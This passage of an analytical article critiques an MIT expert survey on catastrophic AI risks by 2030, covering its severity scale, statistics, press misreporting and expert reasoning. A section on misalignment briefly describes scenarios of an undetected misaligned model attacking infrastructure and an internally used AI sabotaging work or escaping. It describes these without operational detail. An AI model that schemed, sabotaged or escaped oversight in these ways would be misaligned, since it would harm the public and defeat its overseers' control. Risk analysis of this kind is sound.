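The scale covered harms such as deaths and financial losses but had no column for harm to AI systems, so the researchers told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that the risk of harm to AI systems amounted to nothing, but thought that otherwise they might immediately suffer far more than all the animals ever kept in factory farms. Another expert also considered the harm people might do by wrongly believing that AI systems have welfare.

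Animals appear in the scale only as part of the environment. Endangering a species is an example of substantial damage, and driving species to extinction is an example of severe damage. No level covers the suffering of individual animals, however many AI might affect. Saeri and colleagues say the survey probably undercounts risks to animals for this reason. Hoffmann and Frase define a harmed entity as a person, place or thing, which is broad enough to include animals. Saeri and colleagues could therefore have added a column for animals without abandoning the framework.

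### Why the researchers used one scale anyway

Saeri and colleagues reply that they needed a common scale to compare 24 risks. Anyone who ranks a loss of privacy against a biological weapon has to judge how bad each would be, whether or not they write down the thresholds. The researchers say that they used the best scale they could find and that experts would need a separate Delphi study to agree on a better one.

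With a single scale, experts entered ten percentages for each risk across the two scenarios. Rating all ten areas separately would have required 100, and few people would have finished the survey.

But the need for a common scale doesn't explain why the researchers left the other questions open. They could have told experts in a sentence or two whether to add up losses over five years and whether to subtract benefits. They could also have asked which area of harm experts had in mind, which would have shown how much of each catastrophic probability came from financial losses alone. These choices affect the headline result, because the researchers warn that small changes to the thresholds could move individual risks above or below 10%.

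## How the percentages were calculated and what they mean

A risk's catastrophic probability is the average number of points, out of 100, that the experts who rated it assigned to the top severity level. MIT FutureTech calculated the figures for the other four levels the same way.

Suppose ten experts give catastrophe 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 22 and 40 points. The average is 10 points, so the risk has a catastrophic probability of 10%, although six of the ten put the chance at 5% or less.

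The average weighted every expert equally, regardless of how confident they were or how accurate their past predictions had been. Saeri and colleagues write that the figures summarize "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Nobody knows whether this panel is well calibrated, because its members had no track record of forecasts to check.

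### Whether the points were really probabilities

Several levels of harm can occur in the same five years. For example, AI could contribute to thousands of small privacy breaches, a few large ones and one enormous one. Experts had to make their points add up to 100 across the five levels, so their answers are probabilities only if they assumed that exactly one level would describe the whole period, such as the level of the worst harm.

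Some experts may have divided their points according to how common each kind of incident would be. One explained a privacy rating by writing that substantial incidents would stay common because people use AI more and more, while catastrophic ones were "possible but rare". This could refer to probability or frequency. Someone who expects 999 ordinary breaches and one catastrophic breach is certain that a catastrophe will happen, but would give it only a tenth of a point if they were dividing up incidents. Such answers would make the survey's averages for catastrophe too low. There are too few published comments to tell how many experts read the question this way.

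### How mean severity works

The researchers also turned each set of points into a single score. They numbered the levels from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), multiplied each number by its share of the points and added up the results:

mean severity = (1 × negligible + 2 × minor + 3 × substantial + 4 × severe + 5 × catastrophic) ÷ 100

In an invented example, a risk gets 4 points on negligible, 14 on minor, 32 on substantial, 28.5 on severe and 21.5 on catastrophic. Multiplying these by 1 to 5 in order gives 4 + 28 + 96 + 114 + 107.5 = 349.5, and dividing by 100 gives a mean severity of about 3.5. Dangerous capabilities had almost the same score, 3.49, and the same catastrophic probability, 21.5%, but the other four numbers in the example are made up.

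This score is useful for ranking risks by how bad they are overall, but it doesn't measure expected damage, because the formula gives the step from severe to catastrophic the same weight as the step from negligible to minor. In the example, the catastrophic level contributes 107.5 of the 349.5 points, or 31%. If we instead count the minimum deaths for each level (one for substantial, 100 for severe and about a million for catastrophic), the expected number is roughly 215,000, and all but about 29 of those deaths come from the catastrophic level.

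Risks with the same mean severity can therefore differ in how likely they are to end in catastrophe. Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities both scored 3.49, but the catastrophic probability for competitive dynamics was 16.6%, about five percentage points lower. Its raters must have put more of their points on the middle levels. The catastrophic probability is more useful to someone who mainly wants to prevent the worst outcomes, while someone who also cares about less severe harm might prefer the mean severity.

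### What the 95% intervals cover

Saeri and colleagues give a 95% interval for each average, such as 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. They calculated these intervals by bootstrapping, which estimates how much an average depends on who happened to answer. A computer draws answers at random from the experts' answers, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as there were originally. Some answers are drawn more than once and others not at all, so the new average is slightly different. The computer does this many times, typically thousands, and the middle 95% of the averages make up the interval.

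These intervals do not measure whether the experts are right. If everyone had answered 20%, the interval would shrink to a single point, even if the true chance were 1% or 60%. The researchers call the ranges confidence intervals in the main paper but credible intervals in the supplement. "Credible interval" is misleading here because it usually means a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value, given a statistical model and prior assumptions.

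The intervals are probably too narrow even as a measure of sampling uncertainty. Bootstrapping treats the experts as independent random draws from a larger population, but many volunteered or were recruited through colleagues, and all could see the group's earlier answers before giving their final ones. For either reason, a new panel recruited in another way could give estimates outside the intervals.

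The intervals show that the order of the top risks is uncertain. Weapons and cyberattacks averaged 21.0%, with an interval from 15.1% to 27.5%, and dangerous capabilities averaged half a point higher. Either average could easily have come out five points higher or lower, so the half-point gap is not meaningful.

### What averaging hides

Suppose that eight of ten experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and the other two put it at 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is 20%, though none of the experts thinks the chance is near 20%. If all ten had answered 20%, the mean would be the same. A regulator should probably respond differently to the two groups, because the first has a disagreement that somebody should look into.

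Saeri and colleagues report means but not medians for the catastrophic probabilities, although anyone could calculate the medians from the data they have posted. Readers can also estimate how spread out the answers were from the paper's intervals, because an interval's width depends on that spread and on how many people answered. For dangerous capabilities, the standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average) is roughly 24 to 27 percentage points, depending on how many of the 120 raters stayed until the last round, compared with 30 in the invented group with two experts at 80%.

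So the real answers were spread out almost as much as in that rather extreme example. Nobody can answer below 0%, so a standard deviation larger than the average usually means that many people gave low answers and a minority gave very high ones. The intervals for the five most severe risks also reach further above the average than below it, which is another sign of a few high answers. The medians are therefore probably well below the published averages, though we can't tell from the intervals by how much.

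The researchers noted that the experts' overall severity scores clustered around "substantial" and that the experts disagreed most about the tails, which is where the headline percentages come from.

The median would not necessarily have been a better choice than the mean. If one has no idea which expert in the invented group is right, and gives each a one-in-ten chance of being right, then the chance of catastrophe is 20%, which is the mean. The median would stay at 5% even if the two worried experts raised their estimates to 99%, so it would not reflect their increased concern. But two people who misread the question or exaggerate can quadruple the mean. Some forecasters use a compromise, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 11% for this group. But it falls to zero if anyone answers 0%, and some members of the MIT panel seem to have done that.

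The choice between mean and median matters most when people compare surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 survey of experts and superforecasters, reports median answers. A mean of 20% in one survey and a median of 5% in another could come from two groups with identical opinions.

Averaging can also make disagreement look like uncertainty. Saeri and colleagues note that the panel put a lot of probability on both catastrophe and the middle levels, and they take this to suggest that the experts were uncertain about how bad the harm would be. That may be true of many of them. But if half the panel were sure of substantial harm and the other half sure of catastrophe, the averaged points would also be split between the levels, even though no expert was uncertain. One has to look at individual answers to tell disagreement from uncertainty.

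### Whether the five levels pushed the estimates up

The number of options in a question can affect the probabilities people give. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen called this partition dependence. They proposed that people dividing probability among several options start with equal shares, then adjust too little for what they know. In their experiments, the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but specialists in decision analysis showed it too. In *How Psychological Framing Affects Economic Market Prices in the Lab and Field* (2013), Ulrich Sonnemann, Colin Camerer, Craig Fox and colleagues found signs of it in prediction markets, which suggests that betting money on outcomes doesn't remove the bias.

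The MIT survey had five levels, so an equal split would put 20% on each. An expert who would have said "about 1%" if asked only about catastrophe might have started at 20%, moved down, and stopped at 5% or 10%. This would inflate the estimates for outcomes that most people consider unlikely.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose that every answer blends the expert's belief with an equal split, always in the same proportions. The average for competitive dynamics with pragmatic mitigations was 7%. An equal share is 20%, and 35% of 20 is 7, so the equal split could have made up at most 35% of the answers, even if the raters had believed that a catastrophe was impossible. At that maximum, a reported 10% would correspond to a real belief of about 4.6%. A reported 21.5% would correspond to about 22%, because it is already close to an equal share.

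Some experts may have started from a higher share, because several ruled out negligible and minor harm, believing that AI had already contributed to deaths. That left them with three levels and an equal share of 33%. The same calculation then reduces a reported 10% to about 4%, and 21.5% to about 18%. With either starting share, partition dependence could account for half or more of each estimate near the 10% line but only a small part of the highest ones. The effect on some of the highest estimates could be larger if the bias was stronger for risks with no track record, as Fox and Clemen's results on knowledge might suggest.

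The experts' comments are some evidence against a strong effect. One who rated disinformation left both negligible and minor harm at 0.1%. Another put 70 points on substantial harm from discrimination and 30 on severe harm, which left nothing for catastrophe. A third put 40 on catastrophe from governance failure. None of these is close to an equal split. However, the researchers picked the comments partly for being concrete, and experts who wrote a paragraph to justify a number had probably thought about it harder than those who didn't. The averages are better evidence, because they ranged from below 10% to above 20% under business as usual and fell for every risk when experts considered mitigations, so the experts were clearly responding to the questions.

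A preference for round numbers may also have affected the estimates. One expert who rated overreliance noticed that their estimates for the two scenarios differed by about five points, and wondered how much cognitive bias had influenced their choice of such a round figure. Experts could enter fractions of a point, but someone who thinks an event is very unlikely may write 5 without considering whether they mean 5% or 0.5%. Such errors don't cancel out, because someone who believes the chance is 1% can be wrong by only one point on the low side but by many points on the high side.

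The researchers could have tested for partition dependence by giving half the panel a scale that merged negligible and minor harm into one level. If those experts had put more points on catastrophe than the other half, that would have suggested that the number of levels affected the answers. Saeri and colleagues mention framing effects among their limitations, but only in general terms.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

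The overall chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2030 can't be calculated from the 18 estimates of at least 10% without knowing whether one catastrophe would make the others more or less likely. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. With the actual averages for the five most severe risks and 10% for the other 13, it would be about 91%.

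The risks are not independent. The categories overlap, so a single disaster can count under several of them, and the risks also share causes. Almost every category becomes more dangerous if AI progresses quickly and governments react slowly, and safer if progress stalls.

At the other extreme, the less likely catastrophes could occur only when the most likely one does. The chance of at least one would then equal the largest single estimate, 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. It can't be lower, because a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is itself a catastrophe from AI.

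The true figure is presumably somewhere between 21.5% and 85%, and modest assumptions can change the estimate a lot. For example, there might be a one-in-four chance of a bad future, in which each of the 18 risks independently has a 34% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a three-in-four chance of a good future, in which each has a 2% chance. Each risk would still have a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 48%.

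A different group rated each risk, but these calculations also treat the averages as if the same people had produced them all. An average from 84 people doesn't have to be consistent with one from 120 others.

Saeri and colleagues never asked the experts how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would occur. They warn readers not to conclude that the experts thought this highly likely, since the outcomes are probably correlated. This is fair, but readers can't conclude that the experts thought it unlikely either. One more question for each scenario would have settled what the panel believed, and would have added little to the roughly 300 entries each expert was already making.

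According to MIT Sloan's press release, Neil Thompson, one of the five core researchers, found it "incredibly worrisome" that experts saw a 10% probability across so many areas. The number of areas matters because fixing one problem would leave many others. But if many of the 18 estimates refer to the same few disasters, the number of areas adds less to the total danger than it seems to.

### Why "18 of 24" depends on the 10% line

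The count of 18 uses a 10% cutoff, which Saeri and colleagues call "a descriptive reference level" for comparing the risks, not an objective threshold. All 24 categories would have exceeded a 5% cutoff, with or without mitigations. Only two of the five most severe risks would have exceeded a 20% cutoff.

A count like this also makes small differences look large. A risk averaging 10.1% is on the list and one averaging 9.9% isn't, although their raters held practically the same view. The answers aren't precise enough to support that distinction. False information, one of the five most severe risks, averaged 12.8%, but its interval runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so a slightly different set of similar experts could have put it below 10%. The placement of categories with averages closer to 10% is even less certain.

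In the smaller groups, one person's answer can noticeably change the average. If one of the 34 raters of environmental harm changed an answer from 5% to 80%, the average would rise by more than two points. The same change by one of the 163 raters of lack of transparency would raise that average by less than half a point.

The averages for most categories are around 10% or higher, and none is close to zero. The exact 18-of-24 count is less firm and adds very little to that finding, although PPC Land, a marketing news site, called it "precise".

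The 10% line matters more in the paper than the word "descriptive" suggests, because the researchers also compare it with limits on risk in other industries. The number of averages above 10% does not show whether that comparison is fair.

### How the press reported the percentages

Most of the mistakes in the coverage come from misreading what the percentages refer to. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens by giving a one-in-five chance that AI will either acquire dangerous capabilities for weapons or do harm "that could kill millions". Like the International Business Times headline, this confuses acquiring capabilities with causing a catastrophe. It also combines two categories, "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", which were separate questions in the survey. The answer to each was a little over 20%, and a catastrophe in either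 category could be a $100 billion loss in which nobody dies.

Axios lists the five most severe risks with the correct percentages, but then implies that all five stay above 10% with mitigations. Five risks do stay above 10%, but they don't include competitive dynamics, which falls to 7%, or false information.

International Business Times based its story partly on the one in Axios and simplified the result further. Its headline referred to "one in five" scientists, and it reported that respondents saw a 20% chance of AI doing something catastrophic in the next five years. That turns the estimates for two categories into a single forecast for AI as a whole.

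Journalists are only partly to blame for confusing a 20% chance with 20% of experts. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings*, a page of charts from the project that ran the survey, describes the bars for catastrophic harm as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic". A reporter who relied on that description would have had good reason to write that one in five experts expected a catastrophe. But experts allocated points across the levels of harm instead of choosing one, and the notes that MIT FutureTech attached to its heatmap of the same data correctly explain that the numbers are average allocations.

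The University of Queensland's figure of at least 10% for a catastrophe "from AI" is logically correct, because the overall chance can't be lower than the chance from any one category. But the experts' answers imply a total at least twice as high.

Other outlets did better. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* begins with a "very real risk" of an international catastrophe, as though the panel had assessed one event, but later reports the result for the 24 categories correctly. TechTarget also gets the count right but never mentions that the percentages are averages, so readers could easily conclude that the experts agreed on them. Adding "on average, among those who said they knew the risk" would have prevented this.

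## Which risks were rated most severe, with and without mitigation

Under business as usual, the experts gave the highest probabilities of catastrophe to dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). Power centralization came third at 18.0%, and misalignment, environmental harm and competitive dynamics each averaged about 17%. When the experts assumed pragmatic mitigations, no category averaged more than about 12%.

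The text of Saeri and colleagues' paper gives probabilities of catastrophe for only nine of the 24 categories. The others are in the paper's charts, the posted data and the interactive charts on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website.

| Risk category | Mean severity, business as usual | Catastrophic probability, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophic probability, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
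| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| AI misalignment | – | about 17% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | – | 17% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Governance failure | – | 14% | – |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 7% |
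| Inequality and unemployment | – | – | 11% |

The paper doesn't give the first figure for misalignment, but it reports a fall of eight points to 9%, so the first figure must have been about 17%. The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from PPC Land, which probably read them off the paper's charts. The site got some other results wrong, but its 14% for governance failure agrees with the paper.

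The paper's text does not name the six categories that averaged below 10% under business as usual. They must be among the 15 missing from the table: discrimination, toxic content, unequal performance, loss of privacy, AI security vulnerabilities, loss of consensus reality, disinformation, fraud, overreliance, loss of human agency, devaluation of human effort, lack of robustness, lack of transparency, AI welfare and multi-agent risks. The other nine averaged 10% or more.

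### Why false information is in the top five

Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by mean severity, and the top five differ by only 0.05. That gap would close if every expert who rated false information moved five of their 100 points up one severity level. Competitive dynamics ties for first place in their table, but they leave it out of the executive summary's list of the most severe risks and the conclusion's list of the most important ones.

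False information ranks fifth by mean severity, although at least seven categories had a higher probability of catastrophe, because experts expected relatively high harm from it even without a catastrophe. Those who rated false information thought a catastrophe was less likely than those who rated dangerous capabilities did, but they expected slightly more harm if there wasn't one. The 87.2 points they put on non-catastrophic outcomes had an average severity level of 3.21, compared with 3.08 for the equivalent 78.5 points for dangerous capabilities.

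Environmental harm shows the opposite pattern. Its probability of catastrophic harm was about 17%, but it missed the top five, so the rest of its points can't average more than about 3.12. Some raters seem to have expected little damage. One wrote that the harm is minor or moderate at companies that manage their energy use well, and severe only where such management is weak or absent.

Axios mixed up the two rankings when it reported that the five most severe risks "stood out with higher probabilities" of catastrophe. That is true of dangerous capabilities and of weapons and cyberattacks, but the probability for false information was about four points lower than for misalignment or environmental harm.

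### How experts thought AI could cause mass harm

The published comments explain how some experts arrived at their figures, though not how many people held each view.

On dangerous capabilities, one expert expected AI systems to become more skilled and autonomous, and freely available models to spread, too fast for testing and regulation to keep up. This expert thought novices would then get help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another feared that AI would help amateurs make known weapons and specialists design new ones. A third argued that nobody can contain such capabilities once they spread.

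These arguments support the possibility of a catastrophe better than they support a probability of around 20% within five years. None of the comments includes an estimate of how many groups want to release a pathogen or how much AI would improve their chances of success. The expert who worried about containment also called these risks "low-probability but high-impact", which is hard to reconcile with an average of one in five.

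Another expert started from harm that had already happened, estimating that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Even the upper figure is a tenth of the million deaths needed for a catastrophe, and casualties usually include the wounded. The example supports a rating of severe, as the expert said, but it fits at least as well under weapons and cyberattacks, because soldiers use the drones deliberately.

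The comments on weapons and cyberattacks are mostly about cyberattacks. An expert who tests the security of AI projects had seen criminals build AI into toolkits that they sell as a service. The tools find weaknesses, help write malicious code and personalize attacks, so the buyer needs less skill. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. Another expert argued that if the trend in these measurements continued, by the end of the five years agents would be able to overcome any security challenge that is solvable today. Rich organizations might be able to expand their defences at the same rate, but ordinary people would not.

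The expert who counted present losses from cyberattacks as catastrophic expected losses to stay at that level even with mitigations, but thought society could probably recover. The expert compared the attacks to earthquakes. People in earthquake zones accept that some buildings will fall, and they get better at rebuilding. If attackers and defenders both had capable AI, large attacks would still succeed, but defenders would detect more of them and repair the damage.

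The category also covers biological and nuclear weapons, but none of the published comments describes how an attack with either would happen, so they don't help determine how much of the 21% refers to mass death and how much to financial losses.

### Whether misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe by 2030

One expert gave the most detailed argument about misalignment, which has three steps. First, by 2030 AI models will reliably complete software tasks that take a human engineer 40 to 80 hours. Second, some of these models will be misaligned. Third, developers will fail to notice at first, and by then a misaligned model would be capable of a long and sophisticated cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The expert based the first step on benchmark trends, but for the other two mentioned only unspecified empirical and theoretical reasons. The comment therefore offers little to persuade a reader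 who doubts that misalignment is likely or that it would stay hidden.

Another expert described a laboratory accident in which someone lets an AI system run biological experiments and the system, while trying to solve its assigned problem, creates a dangerous virus that escapes. This could happen even if the AI doesn't want power or deceive anyone, but people would have to give it control of a laboratory that can produce such a virus, and do so without adequate checks.

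One dissenting expert thought the next five years would bring many narrow agents instead of a single superintelligence. Each would pursue a limited goal, such as higher profits or more user engagement, and many would do some economic or social damage. The expert therefore put more probability on the middle of the severity scale. In this expert's view, a single superintelligence would be more likely to produce an extreme outcome, because it would either be aligned or cause a catastrophe.

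One expert made the more basic objection that no existing AI tool can create its own goals. The expert allowed that large developers might be testing such systems privately, but did not expect them to release any. Keeping a system private would protect the public from some dangers, such as misuse by criminals. It would protect less against misalignment, because a system that its developer uses internally could still sabotage work or escape.

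### Why experts feared competition and concentrated power

The experts who rated competitive dynamics wrote mainly about what companies would do under pressure. One expected firms to release models even when they privately understood that great harm was likely. This expert wrote that car and chemical manufacturers have behaved this way before, and that the pressure would be stronger in AI because the winner might take the whole market. Another feared that companies would rush to let AI systems improve themselves.

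One expert thought the race would be fairly easy to slow because developers have a selfish reason to avoid an AI equivalent of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in the US: it would turn the public and regulators against them. They could form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders, whose members would police one another, share safety research and agree on minimum standards, perhaps with a small push from government.

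This proposal is reasonable for a handful of companies in one country. But a developer that refused to join could still cause the accident, and a company that thought it could win the race would be the most tempted to refuse. The category also includes competition between states, which have no insurer to answer to. The expert said they were less certain about the international situation.

Governance failure raised similar concerns. One expert gave it a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe and saw it as a direct cause of racing and unsafe deployment. The expert gave the example of a country that secretly develops autonomous weapons, which then threaten people far outside the conflict they were built for.

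On power centralization, one expert pointed to the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Its ten largest companies were by then mainly AI companies and made up 38% of its value. The expert said their share had roughly quadrupled in five years and that, if the trend continued, all the other companies together would make up only a quarter of the index in another five years. The expert conceded that the growth might be a bubble.

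This is weak evidence for a catastrophe. Today's ten largest companies are by definition ones whose shares did well, so tracing them back in time exaggerates how much the market has concentrated. A high share price is also very different from the loss of democracy or privacy that the scale describes.

Another expert described a more direct route, in which the three largest private AI companies gather enough data to become very powerful, then sell the data to the government, which uses it for surveillance. That could lead to the "total surveillance state" that counts as catastrophic. Each step has smaller-scale precedents, so the disagreement is mostly about how far it could go in five years.

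### Whether false information could cost $100 billion

The expert who made the strongest claim about false information said that no amount of money could keep the damage below $100 billion over five years. This expert mentioned misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic and the cost of online scams, and suggested that a single viral AI-made post about a country's trade balance could lead to tariffs worth trillions of dollars.

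The scams don't belong under false information, because scammers mislead people on purpose. Another expert who rated false information wrote about governments that use it to stay in power, which is also deliberate. If many raters included deliberate deception, part of the 12.8% repeats what others put under fraud or disinformation. A post could be blamed for the cost of the tariffs only if it changed a government's decision, and a government that already wanted tariffs would have found another justification.

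An expert who disagreed thought AI could make things only so much worse, because many people already know little about public affairs and believe false claims from television and other mainstream sources. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform people's beliefs about politics. It is less reassuring about practical matters. Someone who gets the wrong dose of a medicine from a chatbot, for example, might otherwise have asked a pharmacist.

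### How much difference mitigation made

With pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell in every category, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, with a median fall of 0.44. For dangerous capabilities, the share assigned to the catastrophic level fell by about 10 percentage points from 21.5%. If those 10 percentage points had all moved down one level, to severe, the mean would have fallen by only 0.1, less than it fell in any category. Unless most of them moved nearly to the bottom of the scale, the experts must have expected less harm at the other levels too.

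Saeri and colleagues report that ratings fell significantly in all 24 categories, with large effects. Their test compares each expert's two answers, so the result means that experts consistently gave lower ratings when they assumed mitigation. This is expected, because the second scenario was the same world with more effort to reduce the risks, and it is not evidence that those efforts would work.

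Five categories stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were at 12%, while two others, power centralization and "inequality and unemployment", were at 11%. MIT describes this as "many risks", which somewhat overstates five out of 24. Like the count of 18, the list is less certain than it looks, because a slightly different group of experts could well have given an average below 10% for a category now at 11%. Misalignment, at 9%, is only two points below power centralization.

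The comments quoted in the paper explain why these five risks would persist, but not always why they would be catastrophic. On environmental harm, the quoted expert says that data centres and large models will keep consuming energy and straining resources. Environmental damage counts as catastrophic only if it devastates a continent or more, and none of the published comments explains how data centres could do that by 2030. One expert called environmental damage a risk that was already severe without AI, with AI adding a significant portion. Raters who thought this way may have partly blamed AI for climate change as a whole. With only 34 raters, a few such answers could have raised the average noticeably.

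### Why some risks fell further than others

The estimated probability of catastrophe fell by ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, nine for weapons and cyberattacks, and eight for misalignment. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons why these high-rated risks fell the most. Experts may have thought that practical measures work better against them, or mitigation may already be under way. The higher estimates may also have had more room to fall, since an estimate of 8% can't drop by ten points. The researchers say they can't tell from their study which explanation is right.

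The second explanation is the least convincing. Business as usual included existing practices, so work under way in September 2025 should have lowered both estimates. That work could explain a larger gap only if experts thought it would be easy to expand.

The published figures allow a rough test of the third explanation. If only the starting level mattered, every risk should fall by about the same proportion. Of the seven risks with both figures, five fell by roughly 40% to 47%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, misalignment and false information. But competitive dynamics fell by almost 60% and environmental harm by only about 30%. Both started at about 17%, as did misalignment, but competitive dynamics ended at 7%, misalignment at 9% and environmental harm at 12%. The starting level can account for much of the pattern, but the experts also seem to have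 thought that a race between developers is easier to mitigate than environmental damage.

This fits poorly with the authors' explanation of why some risks persist. Drawing on the experts' comments, they attribute much of the persistence to economic and political structures. Large companies can afford more computing power, access to the best models brings further advantages, and commercial and political power reinforce each other. The authors also cite the gradual disempowerment argument, which is that ordinary people have influence partly because economies and governments need their work and cooperation, so they may lose some of that influence if AI can replace them.

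Power centralization and inequality may plausibly resist mitigation because they are structural problems, but that explanation doesn't fit competitive dynamics, which fell proportionally more with mitigation than any other risk with published figures. A race is also a structural problem, because each developer has a reason to hurry even if all of them would prefer to slow down, and better technical safeguards don't remove that reason.

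The wording of the scenario may explain this. Experts had to assume that organizations and governments make an effort to address the risks, but the difficulty with a race is getting them to make that effort when their rivals might not. That assumption treats much of the problem as already solved, so the fall to 7% doesn't show that experts thought a race would be easy to stop in practice.

PPC Land's claim that the five persistent risks are not primarily technical problems goes further than the paper and doesn't fit dangerous capabilities. The expert quoted in the paper on this risk blamed the way new abilities emerge as developers build larger systems, which makes those abilities hard to predict and control. Better methods of testing and controlling AI systems would help with that.

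### What experts imagined when they assumed mitigation

The researchers described pragmatic mitigations in a single sentence, and experts' comments reveal different assumptions about what these would include. For dangerous capabilities, one expert assumed controls on computing power, mandatory tests before release, and rules that apply once a model reaches a certain level of capability. For misalignment, another expected much of the reduction in risk to come from slowing AI progress and forcing developers to adopt basic internal security. These policies are ambitious, and companies would resist some of them.

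Experts who rated power centralization assumed that mitigation would achieve much less. One wrote that pragmatic mitigations "target safety, not competition", and that antitrust cases move slowly. Another thought that small pragmatic measures could not correct the market, which would take regulation on an unprecedented scale.

At least one expert counted slowing the whole industry as pragmatic, while others did not count breaking up its largest companies. If most raters made the same judgments, power centralization would look more persistent than misalignment even if antitrust law would work very well. The difference between the two risks could reflect which policies raters considered realistic rather than which problem is harder to solve.

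The phrase "cost-effective" also caused problems. An expert on overreliance objected to it because the nuclear industry does not save money on safety, and argued that a cost-effective approach would still leave substantial harm. Two comments on other risks refer to "low-cost" measures. A cost-effective measure can still be expensive, as a $10 billion programme would be if it prevented a $100 billion disaster. Experts who took the phrase to mean cheap would have expected less from mitigation than those who didn't.

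Some experts may also have resisted the assumption that mitigation would happen. The expert who wrote about governments using false information saw no realistic chance that governments would act against it, but the question was how much harm would remain if they did. An expert who answered based on how likely mitigation was would give an answer close to their answer for business as usual.

These differences matter most for comparisons between risks. A government can't use the figures to decide whether another dollar would do more good against cyberattacks or inequality, because the experts who rated the two may have had entirely different programmes in mind. The differences matter less for the overall result that mitigation would help but leave considerable risk, because they could have pushed the estimates in either direction.

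### What worried the experts most

The researchers also asked the whole panel to name up to three top concerns, without ranking them.

| Risk category | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

PPC Land adds that 18% chose misalignment. It also reports, wrongly, that fraud and scams came first.

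The experts largely disagreed about which risks belonged in the top three. Almost three-quarters of them left out even the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks. It was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been if everyone had picked three risks at random, in which case each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of the panel.

These results probably come from the last round only. Saeri and colleagues say they asked all 272 experts this question, but the percentages don't fit 272 answers. For example, 58 people out of 272 would be 21.3%, and 59 would be 21.7%. All the published figures fit a total of 213, one fewer than the number who completed all three rounds.

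Three of these five are also among the five most severe risks, where competitive dynamics and false information replace disinformation and loss of consensus reality. The authors suggest that such differences, including the gap between eighth and 20th place for overreliance, may arise because people choose prominent risks outside their own field, or because experts care about harms that the severity scale does not capture well.

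The experts' explanations support the second suggestion, because they used very different criteria:

- One left out privacy breaches, although they are very probable, because governments and companies are likely to deal with them. This person chose overreliance instead, as a slow loss of judgement that would be very hard to reverse.
- Another chose loss of human agency because few people would work on it in the next five years, when there might still be time to prevent the worst outcomes.
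- A third chose unequal performance because biased systems already influence court decisions and organ transplants.
- A fourth included competitive dynamics because it contributes to many of the other risks.

These reasons all differ from expecting the most harm by 2030, so the two rankings can differ without being inconsistent. For example, if people gradually lose the ability to make decisions without AI, most of the damage may come after 2030, and the severity question would not count it. An expert could reasonably give overreliance a low severity rating and still put it among their three greatest concerns.

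Some votes may also have gone to the wrong category. The expert who mentioned court decisions also chose weapons and cyberattacks, but explained that choice by citing phishing, cloned voices and impersonation, which the survey counted under fraud and scams. Another called multi-agent risks "ineffective alignment of AI with human values". A few such mix-ups could change the order, because only about four votes separate second place from fifth.

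### Why AI welfare is missing from the charts

Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main figures because the severity scale did not cover harm to AI systems, and the 48 experts who rated this risk adapted the scale in different ways.

One expert took the AI welfare risk to mean suffering by AI systems and was almost certain that it amounted to nothing. Another also doubted that AI systems could suffer, but expected at least low and medium levels of harm from people's bad decisions about AI welfare. This expert considered catastrophic decisions of that kind reasonably likely in the 2030s, mostly after the period the survey covered. The two gave nearly opposite ratings, but they were rating different harms, so an average of such answers doesn't measure opinion about a single risk.

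A third expert named AI welfare as one of their three greatest concerns. They feared that treating advanced systems as mere tools, without considering whether they might be sentient, would set a dangerous precedent. The moral argument requires only that the possibility of sentience be worth taking seriously, so someone could accept it and still give a low chance of catastrophe by 2030.

The authors removed AI welfare from the charts but kept it in their totals. They write that all 24 risks had at least a 5% probability of catastrophe even with mitigations, which would have to include AI welfare. That is surprisingly high for a risk that at least one rater considered almost impossible, and it may come from people who were rating harm to humans. The authors also describe AI welfare's ratings as low, so it is probably one of the six risks that fell short of 10% under business as usual. If so,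 removing this category, which the authors consider unreliable, would leave 18 of 23 risks at 10% or higher.

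## Who is vulnerable and who is held responsible

The panel judged AI users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks. It gave most of the responsibility for addressing them to governance actors and the companies that build general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues argue that this split gives those who could reduce the risks too little reason to do so. Several panel members disagreed with the majority about who should act, partly because they understood "responsible" differently.

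### The seven actors and the two ratings

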